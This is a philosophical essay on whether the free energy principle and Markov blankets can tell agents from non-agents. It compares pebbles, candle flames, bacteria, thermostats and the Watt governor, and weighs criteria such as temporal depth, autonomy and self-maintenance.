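In 2013 Friston thought that a candle flame could not have a Markov blanket, because escaping gas destroys any pattern of molecular interactions almost at once. Beck and Ramstead instead allow the boundary to move through the material. Their algorithm labels each part of a system, at each moment, as object, boundary or environment. A part must join the boundary before it can change from object to environment. They assume that the object and the environment interact only through the boundary, and the algorithm searches for the labels that give the simplest account of the whole system's motion.

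The new algorithm was tested on four simulated systems, including Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls in which a ball that swings in at one end knocks out a ball at the other. An older method with fixed boundaries always picked out the middle ball as the object. The new algorithm usually labelled the moving balls as the object and the still ones as the environment, with a boundary that appeared only briefly during collisions. In its next most common result, it labelled the still balls as the boundary between an object on one side and an environment on the other.

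Beck and Ramstead tested the algorithm on 200 simulated flames burning along a fuse. It usually labelled the flame as the object, with boundaries at its front and back, but sometimes labelled the burnt part of the fuse as the object. The variable that best tracked the flame's position was part of the environment, while the internal variable tracked the heat released. In a simulated cell, the algorithm found five objects, but two were early and late forms of the membrane, and two were loose and tight forms of the nucleus.

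The strangest result came from the Lorenz attractor, a set of equations for a single point that circles chaotically around two loops. The algorithm labelled the same point as the object when it was near one loop, as the environment when it was near the other, and as the boundary in between.

These successes are weak evidence that the systems have real boundaries, because the algorithm is designed to find the best place for a blanket on the assumption that one exists. Beck and Ramstead did not compare it with a model that had no blanket. They also deny that the labels have any metaphysical significance. They value the labels for compressing and predicting data, although this version of the algorithm is not yet reliable for prediction.

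Even a well-supported boundary would not settle whether a system is an agent. We could draw a moving boundary around an animal or around a flame on a fuse. To tell them apart, we would have to look at what each does when its supplies run low. A hungry animal may go looking for food, while the flame burns only what is next to it.

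## What separates a pebble from an agent?

A pebble, like a bacterium, has an inside, a surface and surroundings. Its minerals can serve as internal states, the pressure and warmth that reach its surface as sensory states, and the heat it gives off after sunset as an active state. If the surface is a Markov blanket, the free energy principle describes the pebble as inferring the state of the beach, just as it describes a bacterium as inferring the state of its dish. Van Es and Kirchhoff call this the pebble challenge. Because the principle covers both stones and organisms, it isn't enough to identify which of them are agents. Pebbles and bacteria may both lack an exact blanket, so requiring one doesn't solve the problem.

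In 2007, Friston and Klaas Stephan asked how a plant differs from a stone, and answered that a plant exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings, while a stone is largely at equilibrium. Later versions of the theory require a nonequilibrium steady state, which a system can maintain only through continual exchange. A pebble fails this requirement because it needs no such exchange to remain a pebble. But a metal bar with one end in a fire and the other in ice meets it, and nobody thinks the bar is an agent. A butterfly meets it less well than the bar does, because its state changes greatly as it develops from a caterpillar.

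### Kinds of particle

In their 2022 paper on paths, Friston and colleagues draw three distinctions among things with Markov blankets, which they call particles whatever their size.

| Kind of particle | Defining feature | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inert | Has no active states | A black hole, seen from outside |
| Active | Has active states | A cell |
| Dissipative | Random noise affects its path | A tiny bead in water |
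| Conservative | Noise averages out, so it follows the path of least action | A thermostat |
| Ordinary | Its active states directly influence its internal states | A pebble, on one way of dividing it |
| Strange | Its active states influence its internal states only through its senses | A fish |

Internal states can affect the outside only through active states. An inert thing has none, so nobody can tell from outside whether its interior is minimising free energy. Friston and colleagues conclude that the free energy principle supports claims about inference only for active things. They think this rules out panpsychism, the view that everything has some form of mind.

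But very little is inert in this sense. Van Es and Kirchhoff point out that a pebble warms the air, diverts the water around it and shifts the stones next to it. In 2019 Friston had drawn the line between active and inert differently, using a quantity called information length, which is roughly a measure of how widely a system's internal states vary. A single pebble's information length is small, but the countless pebbles on a shingle beach each respond a little differently to sun and waves, so a large enough beach might match a bacterium. Van Es and Kirchhoff object that this gives only a difference of degree, which would not matter if agency came in degrees. The bigger problem is that the beach would score highly just because it has so many parts.

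The second distinction mostly separates small things from large ones. In an hour, collisions with water molecules typically move a free bead 4 micrometres wide about 27 micrometres in any given direction. A stone 4 centimetres wide, suspended in the same still water, would drift only about a quarter of a micrometre. Friston and colleagues accept that arguably all large things are conservative. Following a path of least stochastic action is therefore no sign of agency, because by that standard a pebble would be more of an agent than a bacterium, which is small enough for the water to knock it off course.

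### Cost and information

Friston and colleagues nevertheless argue that conservative particles look purposeful. Their argument uses expected free energy, which they calculate for the possible future paths of a system's internal and active states:

expected free energy = expected cost − expected information gain.

The penalty for a sensation is its surprisal, so sensations that are unusual for a system carry a larger penalty than its usual ones. The information gain is how much new sensations would change, on average, the best estimate of what is outside the system.

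One of their simulations shows what the second term does. A simulated eye looks at a face that may be upright, inverted or rotated, and sees only a small part of it at a time. The simulation included no preferences among sensations, so only the information gain mattered. If the three orientations are equally likely, a glance at a spot that looks the same in all three gains no information. A glance that separates one orientation from the other two gains 0.64 nats on average, and one that separates all three gains 1.10. The eye always moved to the spot with the highest expected gain. After it looked at a spot, there was little left to learn there, so it moved on, as human eyes tend to do.

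This is a sensible way to program an explorer, but the proof that conservative particles minimise expected free energy shows much less about whether they explore. Friston and colleagues prove that, for such a particle, the expected free energy of a path equals the path's surprisal, so the path with the lowest expected free energy is just the most probable one. This is as true of a pebble with active states as of an animal. Without noise, the information gain also reduces to a measure of how varied the particle's sensations could be along that path, whether or not the particle uses them.

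The last distinction comes closer to what we usually mean by an agent. In a strange particle, the internal states respond only to the sensory states, so the particle's own actions are hidden from them, as is the outside world. Both help to cause what the particle senses. If we read the internal states as a belief about the hidden causes of its sensations, that belief covers its actions too, and the particle seems to infer what it is doing. Friston and colleagues give the example of a fish looking for food. On their reading, the fish believes that it moves through the water in a way that happens to bring food to its mouth. Its muscles make this belief come true, although the fish does not know that it is swimming.

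This does separate the fish from a pebble, at least if we follow van Es and Kirchhoff in treating the pebble's surface molecules as sensory states and the molecules just beneath them as active states. The active layer touches the interior and heats or cools it directly, which makes the pebble an ordinary particle.

But a thermostat seems to be a strange case, because it has the same arrangement of influences as the fish. Its heater warms the room, the room warms the sensor, and the sensor controls the switch, so the heater affects the switch only through the sensor. Friston and colleagues accept that what they call sentient behaviour can be basic to the point of being trivial, and mention a thermostat as a weak case. They suggest that animals differ from thermostats in having models that reach further into the future.

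### Planning ahead

In 2024 the philosopher Majid Beni and Friston made this difference their criterion for agency. They argued that an agent in the full sense needs a generative model with temporal depth, one that covers the later consequences of the different actions the system could take. They compared a cooling cup of tea, natural selection and a person about to drink the tea.

A cup of tea cools at a rate that depends on how much warmer it is than the room. If one cup has cooled from 80 degrees to 50 and an identical cup starts at 50, the two cool in the same way from then on. Nothing in the tea represents its later temperature. Beni and Friston still count the tea as goal-directed in a very basic sense because it persistently approaches room temperature. Mayr would say it has an end point but no goal.

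Evolution is a harder case because it produces such well-adapted results. Beni and Friston reject the idea that natural selection favours genes because they will be useful later, since selection acts only on organisms that already exist. It doesn't compare the offspring that different mutations would produce and then choose a mutation. In their terms, evolution minimises free energy but not expected free energy.

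The drinker does compare possible futures. She can add cold milk, wait, or take a small sip to check how hot the tea is. Suppose that a burnt tongue is 1 nat worse than waiting, and a harmless sip is no worse than waiting. If she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the tea is too hot, a sip has an expected penalty of 0.5 nats and an expected information gain of 0.69 nats, so it has a lower expected free energy than waiting. If she is 95 per cent sure that the tea is too hot, the penalty rises to 0.95 and the gain falls to 0.20, so waiting is better.

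Friston and another group had made a finer distinction in 2023, between three kinds of behaviour. Reactive behaviour responds to the present situation, as a reflex does. Sentient behaviour, in their sense, depends on the expected consequences of actions. Intentional behaviour also starts from a chosen end state and works backwards to find the steps to it. One of their test problems was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. The player often has to move a disc away from its final peg, which makes sense only in light of the final arrangement.

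These distinctions are useful, but it isn't always clear whether the depth belongs to the system or to the model fitted to it. Van Es (2020), in *Living models or life modelled*, distinguishes models that scientists use to understand an organism from models that the organism itself uses to find its way around. Anyone can write a deep model in which the tea compares the futures of staying hot and cooling down, and always prefers to cool. That model would predict the temperature well. We prefer the simpler model, but that preference alone does not show whether the tea compares futures.

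Beni and Friston also describe the difference in terms of memory. They call planning non-Markovian and the tea's cooling Markovian, meaning that the tea's next state depends only on its present one. That can't be the right dividing line, because whether a process is Markovian depends on which variables we include. The drinker's behaviour looks non-Markovian if we record only her hand movements, but it may become Markovian if we also include the present state of her brain, where her memories and plans are. And a steel needle's behaviour depends on whether it has touched a magnet, but the needle does not plan anything.

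A better way to find out is to intervene. If somebody tells the drinker that the jug contains salt water instead of milk, she doesn't pour it, although neither the tea nor the jug has changed. Her action depends on something in her that represents the result of pouring. We could look for that representation in her brain, disturb it, and see whether she chooses differently. The tea has nothing to disturb in this way. So temporal depth can be a fact about a system if we establish it by experiment and not just by choosing a model that fits.

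By this test, a drone that compares several routes around a storm has more temporal depth than a bacterium. Whether that makes the drone more of an agent depends on whether an agent also needs goals of its own.

### Processes that keep each other going

Enactivism, a school of thought in cognitive science, holds that mind and agency grow out of the way a living body keeps itself going. In 2018 Michael Kirchhoff, Friston and others brought this idea into the free energy principle by distinguishing mere active inference from adaptive active inference. Two pendulums that hang from the same beam and synchronize show the mere kind. An organism shows the adaptive kind because it can also change how it interacts with its surroundings, for example by moving somewhere else when conditions threaten it.

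Van Es and Kirchhoff attribute this ability to autonomy, which they define by two conditions. The first is operational closure, which means that each process in a set enables, and is enabled by, at least one other process in the set. One process enables another if the other depends at least partly on it to continue. The second is precariousness, which means that each process would stop without the processes that enable it.

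A cell meets both conditions. Its metabolism makes the material for its membrane. The membrane keeps the contents together and lets the cell control what goes in and out, including the food its metabolism needs. The metabolism and the membrane therefore depend on each other, and if the metabolism stops, the membrane decays.

Van Es and Kirchhoff consider four processes for a pebble: the flow of water, the presence of other hard stones, the movement of the pebble and the wearing down of its surface. The flow moves the pebble, and the first three processes all help wear it down. But the wearing down does not keep any of the other three going, so the processes do not form a loop. The pebble lasts because stone is hard, and it would last longer if all four processes stopped.

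This explains the difference much better than noise or active states could. However, a candle flame may also meet the two conditions. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax, the burning vapour produces more heat, and each process stops without the other. A defender can reply that a flame, unlike the cell, does not make a boundary or regulate its supplies. That seems right, but then the explanation relies on those further abilities as well as on the loop, and they are close to the conditions that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde had already set.

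Van Es and Kirchhoff then tried to express autonomy in terms of the free energy principle. They gave each process its own Markov blanket and put a larger blanket around the whole set. But a beach can have nested blankets too, one around each pebble and one around the whole beach, so they also had to capture the enabling relations. The nearest notion in the theory is coupling, in which two things influence each other, but it does not fit well because enabling can run in only one direction and coupled things may disrupt each other.

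Van Es and Kirchhoff's translation also had difficulty with precariousness. In it, each process receives a highly predictable influence from the processes that enable it. If one of those stops, the influence becomes very surprising, the next process is likely to fail, and the failures could spread through the whole network. Real organisms are not always so fragile, since they often have several ways of keeping a process going. Van Es and Kirchhoff concluded that the free energy principle can so far reproduce only a limited version of autonomy.

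### Lasting without staying the same

Nave's *A Drive to Survive* (2025) makes a more basic objection to the free energy principle, which represents an organism's drive to survive as a tendency to keep showing its most likely pattern of activity. Nave argues that this description fits any stable lifeless thing and misses what is distinctive about organisms, which are unstable and have to produce themselves continually through metabolism. A pebble left in a drawer for a year barely changes, but a cell left there soon dies because its parts break down and it runs out of material to replace them.

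Brain Inspired's *BI 242 Kathryn Nave*, a podcast interview about the book, presents an alternative called constraint closure. A constraint is something that channels a process without being used up in it, as an artery channels blood. A set of constraints is closed when each depends on others in the set to maintain it. For example, the arteries carry oxygen to the heart muscle, and the heart pumps the blood that keeps the artery walls alive. An organism can change a great deal without breaking such a loop, so a caterpillar can become a butterfly and remain the same living thing. A candle flame lacks closure because it neither makes nor repairs the wick that channels its wax.

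Defenders of the free energy principle reply that the version based on paths no longer assumes a steady state. This answers the objection about butterflies but not the one about metabolism, because the theory still starts with a system that already has a blanket. Friston and colleagues themselves list as an open question whether self-production can be understood as building a blanket.

The other reply is to apply the principle directly to metabolism. *Message Passing and Metabolism* (Parr, 2021) does this by treating a network of chemical reactions as if it were solving an inference problem. This may well help biochemists model such networks, but it assumes that living systems flow towards a steady state, which Nave rejects. It can describe how a working metabolism behaves without explaining why a cell must make its own enzymes and a pebble need not.

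### Constraints and time in recent theories

Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, look for agency in the way a system makes its own constraints. First, the system's own workings must condense many microscopic details into a few quantities, a process they call internal coarse-graining. Second, those quantities must limit what the microscopic parts do next. Horibe and Suzuki call this downward causation, but they don't mean a new physical force. Third, the system must generate these constraints itself, not receive them from a designer.

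| System | Condenses details | Result constrains the parts | Makes its own constraints | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling stone | No | No | No | No agency |
| Watt governor | No | Yes | No | No agency |
| Large language model | Yes | Yes | No | No agency |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes | Minimal agency |
| Human | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fullest agency |

When the surroundings of the gut bacterium *E. coli* get warmer, it turns down the genes it uses for respiration before the oxygen runs out. Warmth usually means it has entered an animal's gut, where oxygen is scarce. Temperature thus stands in for many details of the environment and controls the activity of many molecules in advance. When experimenters reversed the usual relation between warmth and oxygen, the bacteria evolved a weaker response.

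Horibe and Suzuki take this as evidence that the bacterium's constraints are its own. But the response weakened over generations of selection, so the experiment shows that the lineage could change its rule, not that a single bacterium could. A bacterium inherits the rule from its ancestors, much as a governor gets its settings from an engineer. There is a stronger reason to call the constraints its own: each bacterium builds and repairs the molecules that carry them out.

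The entry for the governor is also debatable. Its arms respond to the engine's speed, a single number that results from the motion of a vast number of steam molecules. Horibe and Suzuki say that the arms are physically coupled to the engine directly and don't condense information, but a bacterium's receptors also work by direct physical coupling. The third requirement separates the governor from the bacterium more clearly than the first does.

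That requirement should depend on whether the system maintains its constraints now, regardless of who first put them there. Suppose that chemists assembled an exact copy of a natural bacterium, molecule by molecule. They would have chosen all its constraints, but from then on it would feed, repair itself and divide like any other bacterium. It would be strange to deny that it was an agent just because of its origin.

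López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, build their theory around this continuing maintenance. They object that the free energy principle may describe a pendulum, a power grid, a candle and an organism alike, and can't identify which of them produce their own boundaries and constraints. They keep active inference as a tool for modelling systems that we have already identified as agents by other means.

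López-Díaz and Gershenson argue that self-production necessarily takes time. An enzyme may act in a fraction of a second and last for hours, and the cell has to replace it before too many others have broken down. A cell therefore has to do things now that will matter only later. They think this gives living organisation a primitive form of anticipation, from which agency can develop.

They separate four conditions that other theories often treat as the same. A system is autonomous if it regenerates its own constraints while matter flows through it. It is goal-directed if it tends to keep itself viable. It is an agent if anticipation that arises from its own organisation changes how it interacts with its surroundings. It is open-ended if it can rebuild its senses, its means of acting and its standards of success, and so change what will count as viable for it. They do not present these conditions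 as successive levels, and a system can be autonomous or goal-directed without being an agent.

The pebble doesn't meet the first condition. *E. coli* seems to meet the first three, because it prepares for an oxygen shortage that hasn't happened yet. But it does so by a fixed rule, without comparing this response with what would happen if it kept its respiration genes on. So it probably wouldn't count as an agent in Beni and Friston's full sense, although the route-planning drone might.

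The two criteria classify systems differently because they concern different parts of agency. Temporal depth makes a system better at pursuing a goal, whoever set it. Self-maintenance helps explain how a goal can belong to the system itself, since the bacterium depends on its own success, while the drone can pursue a goal set entirely by someone else. If an agent must pursue goals of its own, self-maintenance is the better criterion for agency, and temporal depth is a way to compare the systems that meet it.

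## Do these principles explain behaviour or only redescribe it?

The best tests for telling a bacterium from a pebble come from biology and experiment. The two variational principles are instead claims that a system makes some quantity stationary or as small as possible. Whether such a claim explains anything depends on how we choose the quantity.

### A score that every system minimises

Take any system free of noise whose state changes according to a rule d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*). Whatever the rule, we can define a score for each path:

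*J* = ∫ (d*x*/d*t* − *f*(*x*))² d*t*.

The stochastic action of the bead in its hollow has the same form, apart from a constant. As with the bead, the path that follows the rule exactly scores zero, the lowest possible score.

Suppose a savings account grows continuously at 5 per cent a year, so that *f*(*x*) is 0.05*x*. A balance that follows this rule from 100 pounds to 105.13 pounds over a year scores zero on *J*, and one that stayed at 100 pounds would score 25. Nobody would say the balance has the goal of keeping *J* low. If the account lost 5 per cent a year instead, we would write a different *J*, and the shrinking balance would score zero on that. The method works for every rule because we build the score from the rule.

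To learn something about the system, we have to specify the quantity independently of the motion it should explain, and keep the same quantity when conditions change. For example, a room might lose 100 watts of heat for each degree it is warmer than the air outside, or 200 watts per degree with the window open. We try two heaters in this room, one with a thermostat and one that always gives out 1,000 watts.

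| Conditions | With the thermostat | With the constant heater |
|---|---|---|
| 10 degrees outside | 20 degrees, using 1,000 watts | 20 degrees, using 1,000 watts |
| 0 degrees outside | 20 degrees, using 2,000 watts | 10 degrees, using 1,000 watts |
| 0 degrees outside, window open | 20 degrees, using 4,000 watts | 5 degrees, using 1,000 watts |

On a mild day, both heaters seem to minimise the difference between the room's temperature and 20 degrees. In cold weather, this proves false for the constant heater, while the thermostat still minimises the difference by using four times the power. The score *J* doesn't distinguish the two heaters, because we would write a new rule for each row and both rooms would score zero every time.

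A claim that a system minimises something can be testable without being a claim about goals. A marble slowed by friction ends up lower than it started in bowls of many shapes, and we can measure its height without knowing how marbles roll. This makes "the marble minimises its height" a testable claim. It is only partly true, because the marble stops in the first hollow it can't climb out of, even if there is a deeper one behind a low ridge.

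The free energy principle is closer to *J* than to the thermostat. In *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics*, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2024) replace surprisal with free energy in the equation for the internal states. This changes nothing near the most likely state, because the two have the same slope there. They call the move "seemingly vacuous" but value the interpretations it makes possible. They argue that, since nobody can observe a thing's internal states from outside, we may tell any story about them that observable evidence supports well enough. But the surprisal comes from what the system usually does, so that usual behaviour can't also count as evidence for the story.

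### The governor as a thinker

The Watt governor, which steadies a steam engine with spinning weighted arms, is a good test case. In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used it as an example of intelligent-looking control without any computing. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) explains that he contrasted it with a computer doing the same job, which would measure the flywheel's speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate a correction and then move the valve. In the governor, the arms and the engine push on each other continuously, with no such sequence of steps and no symbols for the speed or the steam. Van Gelder thought that the mathematics of this coupled motion explained the device better than a description in terms of calculation.

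One objection is that the angle of the arms does carry information about the speed. When the engine runs steadily, the spindle's rate of turning Ω and the angle ψ between the arms and the vertical satisfy

Ω² = *g* / (*l* cos ψ),

where *l* is the length of the arms. If the arms are half a metre long and *g* is 10 m/s², an angle of 60 degrees corresponds to one turn per second, and 45 degrees to 0.85 turns. The philosopher William Bechtel therefore treated the angle as a stand-in for the speed.

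Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, went much further and wrote the governor as an agent doing active inference. In their version, the agent senses the angle ψ and acts on the engine. Its generative model consists of two equations:

ψ = *x* + *z*,  *x*′ = −α(*x* − ψ₀) + *w*.

According to the first, the sensed angle equals a hidden state *x* of the engine plus noise *z*. According to the second, the hidden state returns at a rate α to ψ₀, the angle at which the steam's push balances the engine's load, apart from some further noise *w*. If both kinds of noise follow bell curves, the free energy is a weighted sum of two squared errors:

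*F* = ½*p*(ψ − μ)² + ½*q*(μ′ + α(μ − ψ₀))² + constant.

Here μ is the agent's estimate of *x*, and μ′ is its estimate of how fast *x* changes. The weights *p* and *q* are precisions, meaning one divided by the variance of the noise. Perception lowers *F* by changing the estimate, and action lowers it by changing the angle.

Baltieri and colleagues then choose values that turn this into the equation of a real engine. They make α so large that the estimate goes almost at once to ψ₀ and stays there. They set the precision *p* equal to *k*/*I*, where *I* measures how strongly the flywheel resists changes in its spin and *k* relates the height of the arms to the engine's turning force. They also set the effect of action on the angle to sin ψ₀. The action then follows the equation

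rate of change of engine speed = −(*k*/*I*) sin ψ₀ (ψ − ψ₀),

which engineers derive from Newton's laws for an engine near its steady speed.

These choices are mathematically legitimate, but the result involves very little inference. The estimate stays at ψ₀ whatever the arms are doing, so sensory input has no effect on the agent's perception. Installing a flywheel that is twice as hard to speed up also halves the precision of the agent's sensor, even though the arms haven't changed.

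The model also gives the governor odd expectations. The balancing angle satisfies cos ψ₀ = *G*/*k*, where *G* is the load on the engine. A load 41 per cent heavier lowers the angle from 60 degrees to 45, and the engine runs 16 per cent slower. A mill owner would call that an error, but in the model the governor expects the slower speed, because ψ₀ is whatever angle the load produces.

Baltieri and colleagues argue that the model belongs to the scientist. They call it a category mistake to look for the model inside the governor, because the noise terms express an observer's uncertainty and an observer also chose the value of α. We could just as well treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment. They compare the governor to an electron, which obeys Coulomb's law of electrical force although nobody thinks it measures distances and calculates forces. They conclude that if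 almost any system fits the description, the description may explain little about the systems that really think.

### Is the inference real?

Some philosophers hold that certain physical systems literally make inferences. Alex Kiefer has defended this view, and Jakob Hohwy argues that the brain's predictions depend on internal representations. The governor example doesn't refute them, because other systems could still contain models even if the description that fits a governor was made by hand.

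Instrumentalists regard the inference as part of a scientific tool. Van Es defends this view of the models used with the free energy principle, and Baltieri and colleagues take much the same position. Both warn against treating features of a description as features of the thing described. Van Es, Bruineberg and others say the theory makes this mistake, confusing the map with the territory.

*On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston, 2022) argues that the charge of confusing a model with the thing it models is itself a fallacy. It holds that anything that works as an estimator has beliefs about what it estimates, which leaves no useful distinction between really having a belief and behaving as if one had it. But the length of a metal rod can serve as an estimate of a nearby temperature, so on this usage the rod has beliefs. We may use the word that way, but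 then having beliefs is no evidence that a thing is an agent.

In their 2024 paper, Ramstead and colleagues gave a more careful answer by distinguishing the generative model from what the internal states encode, which other writers often conflate. The generative model belongs to the scientist and covers the inside, the boundary and the outside. The internal states encode at most a probability distribution over the outside, and even that is how things look to an observer. They describe the inference as a "useful explanatory fiction" and say that placing the generative model inside the brain, as much of the earlier literature did, arguably confuses map and territory.

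This answers the charge against the mathematics by conceding most of what the instrumentalists wanted. It also removes a common argument for proto-agency, which is that droplets minimise free energy, minimising free energy is inference, and droplets are therefore simple agents. That argument treats the fiction as fact. Ramstead and colleagues don't rule out that some objects entertain the fiction themselves, but we can't use the principle to find out which.

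*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) draws a more helpful distinction between being a model and having one. To an outside observer, the governor *is* a model of its engine, because the angle of its arms varies with the engine's speed. A brain may also *have* a model, which it uses to make predictions and perhaps to imagine things that aren't happening. We have reason to believe that a system has a model if that hypothesis leads to testable predictions we would not otherwise have made.

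The hypothesis gives no new predictions when applied to the governor. If we disconnect the governor from the engine, the arms drop, as we would expect from gravity alone. However, when someone hears a regular series of tones and one is missing, the brain produces a response when the tone should have come. No sound caused that response, so it is evidence that something in the brain was tracking when the next tone was due. Realism about inference may therefore be right for brains but not for governors.

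### The comparison with physics

Critics often complain that the free energy principle makes no falsifiable predictions. In *The math is not the territory*, Andrews (2021) thinks that both its admirers and its critics have mostly misjudged it, and uses philosophers' work on scientific models to say what kind of thing it is. In *On Bayesian Mechanics*, Ramstead and colleagues welcome this analysis and agree that the principle is a formal structure without specific empirical content. They use it as a method for writing down theories of particular systems and compare it with the principle of stationary action. On their account, mechanics explains how a body comes to move as it does, and a principle explains why the mechanics holds.

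It may be a mistake to ask for an experiment that could refute the free energy principle, since physicists don't test Hamilton's principle by itself either. Even Steven Byrnes, a hostile critic, partly agrees. In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, he calls the principle an unfalsifiable tautology, but adds that every theorem with a computer-verified proof is one too.

This answers the complaint about falsifiability well, but it is a weaker defence of the principle's power to explain. When physicists apply Hamilton's principle, they use the same Lagrangian for a ball, a pendulum and a planet under gravity, and fill in only the masses and distances. Measurements on one system therefore predict what others will do, and can show that the Lagrangian is wrong. Under Newton's law of gravity, for example, Mercury's elliptical orbit should swing round 43 seconds of arc per century more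 slowly than it does. Physicists replaced Newton's theory of gravity but kept the action principle.

But people who use the free energy principle usually build a new generative model for each system, often from the statistics of that system's own behaviour. The model built for a governor doesn't help us predict what a bacterium will do.

Hamilton's principle also rules out some motions. An undriven wheel, for example, can't gain energy on every turn if its Lagrangian is ordinary and doesn't change over time. The free energy principle describes motion as a drift down the slope of surprisal plus some circulation, which fits practically any system with steady noise and a steady state. Its restrictions come mainly from its conditions, especially the Markov blanket, and researchers can test whether a given system meets them.

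Kirchhoff's *Response to Karl Friston* makes a different comparison, between the free energy principle and Galileo's law of equal heights. According to this law, a ball that rolls down one slope will climb to the same height on another. Friction stops any real ball from doing this, so the law holds only in an idealised model. Kirchhoff thinks the free energy principle is a respectable idealisation of the same kind. But we can check Galileo's law by polishing the slopes and watching the ball climb closer to its starting height. A similar check for the free energy principle would be to show that treating a system as making inferences gives better predictions as the system comes closer to having a steady state and a blanket. The simulation in which Aguilera and colleagues' averaged path diverged from the true one suggests that we can't take this for granted.

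Showing that the free energy principle has the same standing as Hamilton's principle in physics would not support the claim that simple systems have agency. A thrown ball obeys Hamilton's principle without having the goal of landing where it does, so obeying the free energy principle would be no better evidence of a goal.

### What a good explanation adds

An explanation can tell us what would happen if we changed something. The full equations for the governor's arms and the engine do this. They show that the engine settles to a steady speed only if

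*bI*ω₀ > 2*Gm*,

where *b* measures the friction on the arms, *m* is the mass of each ball and ω₀ is the engine's steady speed. If the balls are too heavy or the friction is too weak, the engine surges and slows in ever wider swings. An engineer who knows this can add friction. The equation that Baltieri and colleagues recover by active inference describes only the engine's response to the arms and contains neither *b* nor *m*, so it can't give this advice. They could add the arms to the model, but they would have to get the details from the ordinary mechanics.

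Another merit is unification. Newton showed that the force that makes an apple fall also holds the Moon in its orbit. Gravity weakens with the square of distance, and the Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the apple is, so its acceleration should be about 3,600 times smaller. That gives about 0.0027 m/s², which matches the observed value. Newton's law lets us calculate the Moon's acceleration from a measurement of the apple's. But when a governor and a brain both minimise prediction error, and we have fitted a separate model to each, we can't calculate anything about the brain from the governor.

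But the shared mathematics is useful whether or not governors think, because it lets researchers carry techniques from one field to another. Baltieri and colleagues value active inference for this reason, and mention its links with control theory, cybernetics and the physics of systems far from equilibrium.

New predictions come mostly from more specific hypotheses. Byrnes, for instance, accepts that a hypothesis about how the cortex and thalamus work can be true or false. He objects to the free energy principle as a theory of the whole brain, down to the circuit that regulates the heartbeat. An experiment that supports a particular theory of the cortex doesn't thereby support the general principle, and someone who rejects the principle could still accept the theory.

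Descriptions in terms of goals can be useful without any of this mathematics. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, point out that such descriptions are often shorter than a full account of the steps, take less computing, and can suggest hypotheses about how something works. They may also leave things out. "The fox is trying to catch the hare" is a much better summary than a list of muscle movements, and it suggests looking for the senses that guide the chase. "The pebble is trying to stay a pebble" summarises almost nothing and suggests no hypothesis about how a pebble works.

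In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda proposes two requirements for a scientific account of agency. The account must show where agency fits among causes, and it must show that some explanations require agency. The second requirement is hard to meet because a description can be very convenient without being necessary. Claims about pebbles and droplets have not yet met either requirement.

### Goals as something to explain

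Some biologists doubt that agency explains anything, even in organisms. *Biological agency*, a 2025 critique by DiFrisco and Gawne in the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, argues against the idea that all organisms have a capacity for goal-directed activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can account for. It argues that goal-directed behaviour itself needs explaining, and that complex feedback mechanisms, which evolved by natural selection, explain it. For example, some insects lay their eggs on car bonnets, apparently because they mistake the shiny surface for water. Selection explains both why they look for water and why they make this mistake, since flat, shiny surfaces used to be reliable signs of water.

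DiFrisco and Gawne also object to defining goals by plasticity and persistence. Animals proceed towards death from many starting points and despite many interruptions, but death is not their goal. Nor is staying in contact with the ground, which living things also tend to do. They say a goal can explain something only if it is linked to some detectable feature of the system other than the outcome of its behaviour. The only two kinds of goal-directedness they recognise are adaptation by natural selection and the mental representation of goals, which perhaps very few animals have.

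On this account, pebbles and droplets have no goals because they have neither minds nor a history of selection. The account applies awkwardly to the imaginary bacterium that chemists assemble molecule by molecule. This bacterium swims to the sugar exactly as its natural twin does, but its behaviour is not yet an adaptation because it has no ancestors. The machinery inside each bacterium explains why it swims to the sugar, and the natural twin's history explains how it came to have that machinery.

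In *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, Philip Ball agrees that some enthusiasts have set agency up as a rival to mechanism, but thinks they are wrong. For Ball, agency arises from mechanisms, as photosynthesis and melting do. We still use the word "photosynthesis" even though we know it consists of molecules absorbing light and passing electrons along. Selection explains why foxes chase hares, but not which way a hare will turn or when a fox gives up. Similarly, calling hunger an adaptation doesn't explain how it works.

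Ball is right that evolutionary and mechanical explanations answer different questions. But biologists do not yet have laws of agency that hold as exactly across foxes and bacteria as the laws of melting hold for ice. At ordinary pressure, ice melts at 0°C and absorbs 334 joules per gram, whatever its shape. Ball treats a theory that would account for an animal's competing goals and circumstances as still to come.

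The reply also contains a useful test for simple systems. Ball thinks that if we saw tiny inorganic particles chase and flee from each other as animals do, simple attraction and repulsion could hardly explain it, and we would surely find complicated internal structure, with feedback between sensing and propulsion. This also answers DiFrisco and Gawne's demand for a detectable feature other than the outcome. We can look for the brain circuits that control the chase in the fox and for the feedback in the particles, but as far as anyone knows, a pebble has nothing of the kind.

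### Does the end make a difference?

Froese, Karelin and Ikegami (2025), in *Making meaning matter with irruption theory*, raise a problem for anyone who finds ends in very simple systems. If ordinary physical causes are enough to produce a behaviour, the system would behave the same way without the end, so its end-directedness is, as they put it, empirically indistinct from its absence. They criticise, among others, the theory that matter organises itself in whatever way spreads out energy fastest. For example, a thin layer of oil heated from below starts to circulate in a regular pattern of cells, which carries heat upwards faster. The theory covers both the oil and a living animal, but Froese and colleagues find nothing in it that distinguishes behaviour directed at an end from the oil's mere circulation.

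They therefore propose a "participation criterion", which requires that measurements can in principle distinguish a behaviour directed at an end from one that isn't. They add that this difference can't consist of physiological processes that already have a complete explanation, because those processes would then account for the behaviour by themselves.

In their own theory, the difference lies in randomness. They suggest that when an agent acts because of what a situation means to it, its bodily activity becomes less predictable than physical causes alone would make it. They admit that this is speculative. It also faces an old objection to basing free will on chance, which is that a random movement is no more purposeful than a determined one. An unpredictable twitch is as likely to take a bacterium away from the sugar as towards it. Warming the water around a glass bead also makes the bead's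 path more erratic without making it more purposeful.

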